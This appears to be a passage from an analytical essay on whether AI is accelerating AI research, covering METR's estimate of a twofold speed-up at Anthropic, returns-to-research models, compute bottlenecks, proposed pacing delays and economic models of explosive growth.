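In the 80 percent example, the fifth of the work that AI doesn't speed up takes 71 percent of the remaining time. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. If those tasks are choosing directions and judging results, the steps at which AI is weakest will matter more and more. But late gains can be very large. Increasing the share of work that AI speeds up from 80 to 95 percent raises the upper limit on the overall speedup from five times to twenty.

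People change their mix of work when some tasks become easier, but the formula assumes the mix stays the same. If experiments become easier to set up, a researcher may run ten variants instead of one. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company also had more computing power by then. The nine extra variants have some value, but each is presumably worth less than the first, or researchers would have run them before.

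### Code, staff surveys and speed tests

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If this means that coding is eight times faster, and coding used to take 30 percent of a researcher's time, then by the formula research as a whole is about 1.4 times faster. That may be an overestimate, because an agent can produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Another popular statistic, the share of code that AI writes, is even less informative, because it could reach 100 percent without any speed-up if checking the code took as long as writing it used to.

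Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work with AI are unreliable, even though they should cover every step of the research. METR found in a 2025 randomized trial that people are bad at judging this. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent. They took 19 percent longer with it, and afterward they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

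The tools in that trial date from early 2025 and were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown it measured no longer describes current tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) used new data and concluded that AI was probably making developers faster by then. METR had trouble measuring by how much, because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. The trial's finding about self-assessment is still relevant, because if experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool helps at all, their estimates of how much it helps deserve little trust.

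This doubt also applies to the labs' staff surveys. According to *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic reported that heavy users of one of its models put their own speed-up at a median of two times and a mean of more than three, which implies that a few people gave very high figures. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report that Anthropic had published in February, thought a survey of this kind provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way they were framed, and cited its own research showing that the answers tend to be poorly calibrated. The claims became larger in the autumn. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, mentions informal reports by Anthropic staff of a twelvefold gain in productivity.

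Anthropic's training speed-up test measures, without relying on opinion, how much faster a model can make the code for training a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The improvement is striking and reflects a real research skill, but the task has a single score that the model can check repeatedly, so it is the kind of work that suits reinforcement learning best. The starting code also leaves a lot of room for improvement. A lab's engineers have already spent years on the code for its main training runs, so a model is very unlikely to make that code 52 times faster.

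### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Since the separate steps are hard to add up, another approach is to estimate how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly takes this approach. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic from mid-August to the end of October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

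METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

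That interval understates the uncertainty. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the figure for Anthropic alone may be higher because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and further progress barely shows.

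Readers can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers. METR took no payment, but it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

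There are still reasons to take the estimate seriously. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic had itself arrived at nearly the same number. In its public report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The estimate was also higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, since the system card for Claude Opus 5.5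 had already listed a speed-up of 1.5 times or more.

The size of the speedup matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), meeting it requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than computing power or other inputs. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by the middle of July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe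 from those models was low.

### How much of the doubling comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Other causes probably contributed in late 2025, though METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, was not one of them. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". These findings are compatible because AI doesn't need to do the whole job to speed it up. By the arithmetic above, a process goes twice as fast if AI makes about 56 percent of the work ten times faster.

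The strongest challenge to the 80 percent concerns the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers get more done has every reason to give them more chips as well, because ideas are useless until someone tests them. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

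Labor here includes the work of AI. If labor doubles and compute stays the same, progress is 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress with labor alone would take 3.5 times as much labor. If labor and compute both double, the speed of progress also doubles, but 45 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms, comes from compute. AI's share is then at most 55 percent, and less if hiring or other causes contributed. Tadepalli estimates that it is below half.

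AI arguably deserves some of the credit for the extra chips, if the lab bought them because AI had made them more useful. The distinction between AI's work and the added chips still matters for the Boom Loop, because a lab can copy an AI researcher at little cost but has to buy every chip and find the electricity to run it.

The same issue affects Tom Davidson's argument in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Davidson argues that additional labor has already given the labs a roughly twofold speed-up without their running short of compute, which rules out the strongest versions of the view that experiments are the bottleneck. That follows only if research compute did not grow along with the labor. Davidson accepts that a shortage of compute could still slow progress later.

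An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce and that researchers have more experiments waiting than they can run. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its new Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent in the following week. Researchers reassigned most of that capacity almost immediately, and increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the decline.

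Greenblatt's formula also gives a rough check on what staff say. With fixed compute, a twelvefold rise in labor would make progress 3.9 times faster. That is above the top of METR's range, so the twelvefold claim either is too high or applies to only part of the work. Answers from OpenAI's researchers imply a much smaller speedup. In the November study, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep the best coding agents. If 60 percent of the team with agents does as well as the full team without them, agents make the full team about 1.3 times faster. The answer about compute implies about 1.2 times. The exponents are rough, and the answers are guesses about a choice nobody has had to make, but the researchers use the agents every day. Both figures are lower than METR's central estimate of a doubling would suggest. If AI caused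 80 percent of that doubling, it made progress at Anthropic 1.7 to 1.8 times faster, depending on how the credit is split. If it caused half, it made progress 1.4 to 1.5 times faster.

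## Whether faster AI research keeps accelerating

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is consistent with AI research settling at the new pace or with each round of progress shortening the next. The second link of the Boom Loop requires continued acceleration, which is a demanding condition because better AI would have to speed up research faster than new discoveries get harder to make. Published estimates disagree on whether it would, and they are less favorable to the loop when they include the chips that experiments use.

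### The condition for acceleration

In the idea production equation,

growth of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β),

let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. Suppose also that AI has replaced human researchers completely and that the number of chips is fixed. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, which means that research effort R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R, with the constant of proportionality absorbed into θ, gives

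growth of A = θ · A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate of A. If the two are equal, the growth rate is constant, which is ordinary exponential progress. If λ is smaller, A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls.

Researchers usually state this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research, which is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, so each round of research supplies more than enough AI researchers for the next, while an r below 1 means each round supplies too few.

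Take λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, so that r is 1.5. Each time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.25, or about 1.19, and the next doubling takes 1/1.19, or 84 percent, as long. If the first doubling takes time T, all the later ones together with it take no more than

T / (1 − 0.841) ≈ 6.3 T.

If λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months, A would reach infinity in a little over three years. If the two values are swapped, so that λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 and r = 0.67, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before, and A keeps growing without reaching infinity in finite time.

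| Doublings of A | Total improvement | Time if r = 1.5 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times | 3.1 T | 4 T | 5.3 T |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 5.2 T | 10 T | 25 T |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 6.1 T | 20 T | 164 T |

The paths are hard to tell apart at first. After four doublings, the slow case has taken less than twice as long as the fast one, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. After twenty, it has taken 27 times as long. Software on a fixed number of chips must reach some limit, and r could fall well before then as researchers use up the larger gains. An r of 1.5 therefore implies a burst of progress whose size depends on how far away the limits are.

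### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, technology grows at λ/β times the rate of research effort, as derived in the first section. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort. With λ set to 1, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 0.3 for the US economy and 5 for computer chips. Chips are far above the threshold, but a high r produces acceleration only if the technology also does the research. Chips did not design their successors, so progress in chips did not feed back into research effort.

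For AI software, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) starts with the decline in the computing power models need to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It pools this with three estimates based on training and finds that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

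Tadepalli compares this with earlier work from Epoch AI and from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
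| Forethought, 2025 | Doubling times in several domains | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the ranges include values above and below 1. Epoch AI's range for language models is entirely above 1, and it deserves more weight than the one for chess because language models are the relevant technology. But nobody knows how fast the efficiency of language models has improved. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year, some for pretraining alone and some for the whole process of building a model. Dividing these growth rates by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives values from 0.5 to 2.7.

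The other half of the ratio, research effort, is also open to dispute. Tadepalli measures it by headcount, but labs were also adding chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues recommend averaging the growth in staff, computing for experiments, and computing for running AI researchers, weighted by what labs spend on each. They cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If chips for experiments grew that fast and carry the 45 percent weight that Greenblatt's formula gives to research compute, effort grew about 2.7-fold a year and Tadepalli's r drops to 0.91. This calculation is rough, but a modest change in the inputs is enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

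Another bias in the usual estimates of r comes from algorithms that work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10 percent at small scale but makes training four times as efficient at large scale. If a lab discovers the method and then trains with a thousand times more computing power, much of the measured gain comes from the extra chips. A loop running on a fixed number of chips would not get that part of the gain, so the estimates are too high.

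Davidson thinks the effect is small, because labs probably compare successive models every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. In his illustration, the correction reduces an apparent gain of 3.3 times to 2.5 times, which would lower r by about a quarter. That hardly matters if r is 3, but it would lower an estimate of 1.07 to about 0.8, which is below 1.

Data raises a similar difficulty. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI researchers can help filter data and could write some of it, but part of the gain came from collecting more of the web, which a lab cannot repeat indefinitely by running more copies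 of a model. The experiment was small, so the proportions may differ at the leading labs.

All these estimates of r apply to fully automated AI research, which does not exist yet. Tadepalli's model of the transition to full automation requires two kinds of progress at once. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or those tasks will hold back everything else. It also has to become more efficient, because spreading a fixed number of chips over more tasks leaves less computing power for each.

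Tadepalli measures how fast AI takes over tasks using METR's time horizon and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. In his central case, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. That gives returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. Efficiency, at 1.07, is the likelier obstacle. When he varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He rightly warns against reading that as a probability, because the percentage depends on the ranges he chose. He also finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

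Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, roughly three-fifths of that threshold. They also see signs that the figure has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9 percent estimate is probably too high if these engineers overestimate their speed-up, as the developers in METR's trial did.

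### Experiments and computing power

The main objection to the second link is that AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for their own thinking. A lab whose software doubles in efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers, but they will compete for the same chips.

How much this matters depends on whether research labor and computing power are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if better thinking can make up for limited computing power, for example by choosing the most promising ideas or testing them on smaller models. They are complements if more ideas are of little use without the chips to test them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

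Suppose labor and compute have equal weight, and labor rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same. In the standard formula, effective research effort grows about 30-fold if σ is 2, 10-fold if σ is 1, and slightly less than twofold if σ is 0.5. In the last case, no amount of extra labor could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for the loop when the number of chips is fixed:

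- If σ is above 1, the condition is unchanged, and progress accelerates when r exceeds 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, only labor's share of the research effort feeds back. With Greenblatt's 55 percent for labor, r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8.
- If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that discoveries make later ones easier to find.

The middle case is enough to stop the acceleration in the earlier example. With λ = 0.75, the part that feeds back is 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.41, which is less than the β of 0.5. Each doubling then takes about 6 percent longer than the last, whereas it would take 16 percent less time if research didn't need experiments. Only one of the central estimates in the table, Epoch AI's 1.89 for language models, would meet the higher threshold. The case of complements requires a negative β, which seems implausible because, as Whitfill and Wu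 point out, a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If labs responded by using far more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power and researchers are substitutes. They found this in their basic model, where they estimated σ at 2.58.

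But a useful experiment in 2024 was much larger than one in 2014, because the models were larger. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many experiments near the scale of the leading models a lab could afford. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, even though the price of computing had fallen. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labor and experiments perfect complements. More efficient software doesn't remove this constraint in the second version, because it makes each experiment more powerful but also raises the standard for what counts as near the frontier.

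So the same data support both sides of the argument, depending on how one defines an experiment. The second version seems closer to how the largest labs work, since some methods help only at large scale, but its data are worse. There are just 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the lab spent on training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If the assumed ratio was off by the same factor every year, σ would not change, but it would if the true ratio shifted over the decade. The second version is especially sensitive to such a shift because it treats the number of possible experiments as constant.

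Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. Their own models suggest a more limited bottleneck, in which AI improves some parts of training much faster than others. Amdahl's law then applies to computing costs as it does to researchers' time. AI will probably help more with making finished models run faster, which takes little computing to check, than with designing new architectures. Research could therefore accelerate for a time, in a "growth spurt", until the parts that AI improves slowly account for nearly all of the cost.

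AI progress could continue even so, because outside the simplified loop the number of chips keeps rising, and AI companies can buy more as their revenue grows. But if experiments are a tight bottleneck, the pace of progress will depend on the supply of chips.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that might seem to show the acceleration already happening. The data cover the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times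 as fast. At those rates, the loss fell more in the nine months after the change than in the three years before it.

The timing of the change is evidence against AI having caused it, even though GPT-5.3-Codex also came out in February. A model released that month must have been pretrained some months earlier, using methods that researchers had developed before that, when their coding agents were weaker.

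The sevenfold increase is also less dramatic than it looks, because the rate in the slow period was close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but nearly all of the improvement came after pretraining, much of it from reinforcement learning.

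*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI speeding up research. According to this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, and used computing power it had been unable to use before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model at the turning point as two years of research coming to fruition together. Unlike an explanation based on AI systems doing research, this one fits both the flat line and the sudden fall, though AI may still have helped.

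The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. Broader measures of ability have shown no matching break. To explain this gap, METR has suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This hypothesis comes from a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

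Loss can understate progress as well as exaggerate it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

The history of the capability scores is also a reason for caution about what caused the speedup. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and well before agents could do much research. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models produced that acceleration and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Anthropic may have reached the same gain from reinforcement learning later.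 If so, some of the doubling that METR attributes mostly to AI would have happened anyway. So far, the pace at each company has doubled once, at different times, but the second link requires it to rise repeatedly.

### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power it used. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) quotes a commentator who called this significant evidence for a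 takeoff driven by software.

It is some evidence in that direction. Outsiders calculate efficiency by comparing what a model can do with the computing power that went into it. If they overestimated the computing power of recent models more than that of older ones, they underestimated the growth of efficiency, and r would be higher than they estimated. Kaplan also has access to the internal numbers that Tadepalli and others have to guess.

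But a small final training run can follow an enormous amount of experimentation. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 took only an estimated tenth of its research and development compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is close to what Whitfill and Wu's second model implies. His account shows that better algorithms accounted for most of the progress, but not whether people, AI or additional experiments produced those algorithms.

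Telling a self-sustaining loop from a single jump would require several years of data on a lab's staff, chips, AI labor and rate of progress. If progress kept speeding up while staff and chips grew at a steady rate, the loop would be the natural explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of this data, but not enough to tell. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. The clearest test of the second link is therefore still to come.

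### Anthropic's training delay

The companies may also choose to slow down. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no safety incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

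The AI Futures Project expects the six-week postponement to make very little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median delay of two to three days from the group's model, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic could still lose much of its lead over a competitor in those six weeks, but its researchers would keep working, with the same AI systems, on methods that the postponed run can then use.

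A delay in using new models for research would interfere with the loop more directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock used a forecasting model from Lifland's group and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay to superintelligence is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model, but it is still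 modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

In the idea production equation, such a rule would remove the finite end point even if r were 1.5. Research during any 60-day period would depend on models that existed when the period began, so research effort could not grow without limit within it. Progress could still become extremely fast over several periods. The AI Futures Project's figures come from a model of rapid takeoff, so they indicate how much a delay would achieve if the loop is strong, but they are not evidence that the loop is strong.

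A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points to another of Anthropic's measures, moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. Unlike postponing a training run, this reduces research effort. With λ at 0.75, moving a tenth of the research effort would slow progress by about 8 percent until the researchers returned.

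## How gains in AI could spread to the whole economy

Changing one assumption in fairly standard economic models can produce growth far above 2 percent. These models usually assume that the supply of workers and researchers depends on the size of the population. If AI could do the same work, companies could add to that supply by buying more AI, and a richer economy could afford more of it. This would restore the feedback loop between people and ideas that, in Davidson's account, made growth accelerate until birth rates fell.

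### Population and ideas

In a 2021 post for Open Philanthropy, Davidson illustrates the loop by imagining that every 100 new ideas allow the population to double. A small population might need 3,000 years to come up with the first 100. The next 100 take 1,000 years because there are more people to think of them, and the 100 after that take 300 years.

The economist Michael Kremer published the classic version of this model in 1993. He also compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another, and found that their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. Five regions is a small sample, but the two rankings would match by chance only once in 120 tries.

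David Roodman tested the idea on world output in a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy. His data start at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and end at nearly $74 trillion in 2019. He fitted a power law, in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth of Y = s · Y^B

Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55, so each doubling takes 68 percent as long. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the next doubling took 13 years, the one after it 9 years and so on, the doublings would take 41 years in total, and output would be infinite by about 2060. Roodman's own calculation, which uses the whole series and allows for random shocks,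 gives a median date of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

An infinite economy is impossible, and Roodman takes the result as a sign that growth of this kind is unstable and could end in collapse as well as explosion. He also reports problems with the fit. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. By 2019, the world economy should have been growing by more than 6 percent a year, nearly twice the actual rate. An earlier forecast of this type has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues jokingly predicted that the human population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026.

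Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objects that the ancient data are too poor to support any such curve. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single jump would explain the record at least as well as thousands of years of acceleration.

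Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may not predict acceleration at all if more recent data supply one of its main parameters. A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose land accounts for a third of output, and the population always grows until people are back at subsistence. Doubling technology then supports eight times as many people, so research effort is proportional to A³, and the idea production equation becomes

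growth of A = θ · A^(3λ−β).

With λ = 1, growth accelerates only if β is below 3. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the modern US economy is slightly higher, at 3.1 in their 2020 paper (3.4 in the 2017 version). If land's share were a quarter instead of a third, the limit would be 4 and growth would accelerate, so the model's result is inconclusive.

A commenter on Garfinkel's post agreed that the population figure for the year 1 could easily be wrong enough to hide an acceleration or create a false one. But he pointed out that discarding the doubtful numbers also removes much of the evidence against continuous acceleration, and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel mainly argues against a strict version of the claim, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to output and B is 1, but any B above 0 is enough for growth to keep accelerating.

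If growth did come in jumps, there could be another one. Holden Karnofsky makes this point in *A note on historical economic growth*, citing the economist Robin Hanson, who extrapolated from earlier jumps to a future economy that doubles every two weeks or less. Because there have been so few jumps, that figure is little more than a guess. The record is good evidence that growth rates can change enormously, but it can't be used to predict when the next change will come.

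The population loop explains the last 150 years better than the ancient past, because growth stopped accelerating soon after birth rates in the richer countries fell. AI could make up for the slower population growth. More ideas would raise output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. For this to work, AI would have to do nearly everything involved in finding and using ideas, including scientific research, running new companies and improving factories.

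### Automating production and automating research

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined two versions of this change in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*: machines could take over the production of goods and services, or they could take over research. They start from a model by Joseph Zeira, in which production consists of many tasks and automation means that capital does a task that labor used to do:

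Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

K is capital, L is labor, and α is the share of tasks that machines perform. Growth in A raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. In the long run, output per person therefore grows at A's growth rate divided by (1 − α). If A grows by 1.33 percent a year and machines do a third of the tasks, output per person grows by 2 percent. It grows by 4 percent if machines do two thirds, and by 13 percent if they do nine tenths.

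This model implies that automation should have sped up growth and pushed capital's share of income toward 100 percent. Neither has happened, although Aghion and colleagues describe the past 150 years of progress as a long process of automation, from steam and electricity to semiconductors. They argue that this is because one task cannot easily replace another. As machines make some products cheap, spending moves to the tasks that are, in their words, "essential and yet hard to improve". Growth can then remain steady even when nearly everything is automated.

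Automating research is more powerful, because ideas can be used by everyone at once. Suppose machines do all the research but people still do their present share of production. Capital then takes the place of R in the idea production equation. If α is one third, each doubling of A eventually leads to 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 doublings of output and of capital. This gives

growth of A = θ · A^(1.5λ−β),

so growth accelerates if r, or λ/β, is above two thirds. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 0.3, which is too low. If machines took over both research and production, growth would accelerate for any value of r above zero. But when tasks are hard to replace and a few of them remain human, Aghion and colleagues find that the same limits that restrain automated production can prevent explosive growth from automated research.

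### Davidson's estimate of explosive growth

Davidson used both the historical loop and models of this kind in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on whether explosive growth could happen by 2100. He defined explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate. At that pace, electricity would have spread through British and American factories and homes in seven years, instead of the 70 it took from 1880 to 1950.

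Besides using the two kinds of model, Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase, because growth has increased greatly in the past for reasons that economists only partly understand. The growth experts in the best survey he could find seemed to disagree with him. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year through 2100. But nobody had asked them about advanced AI or about unlikely outcomes.

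He put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 10 percent or more. Roughly, he thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive in time, and at least a one in three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. His central estimate, which he called unstable, was about 25 percent, according to the post on the site of the funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He thought stagnation, in which the world economy would take around 50 years to double, was more likely, at about 40 percent.

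AI has progressed so quickly since 2021 that his first factor, the probability that AI could do most human work, now looks much too low. Raising it to 90 percent and keeping the cautious one in three for the second factor, the probability that growth would then explode, gives a 30 percent chance of explosive growth. Most of the remaining doubt is about the second factor, which is a question of economics.

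In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu judged explosive growth from AI this century "about as likely as not". Pethokoukis (2023) welcomed that estimate in *Could AI really generate explosive economic growth?*, but in 2026 he raised objections to explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that, even without new ideas, the economy could grow by more than 30 percent a year if an AI system could do a person's work for less than $15,000 a year and the world invested at least a fifth of its output.

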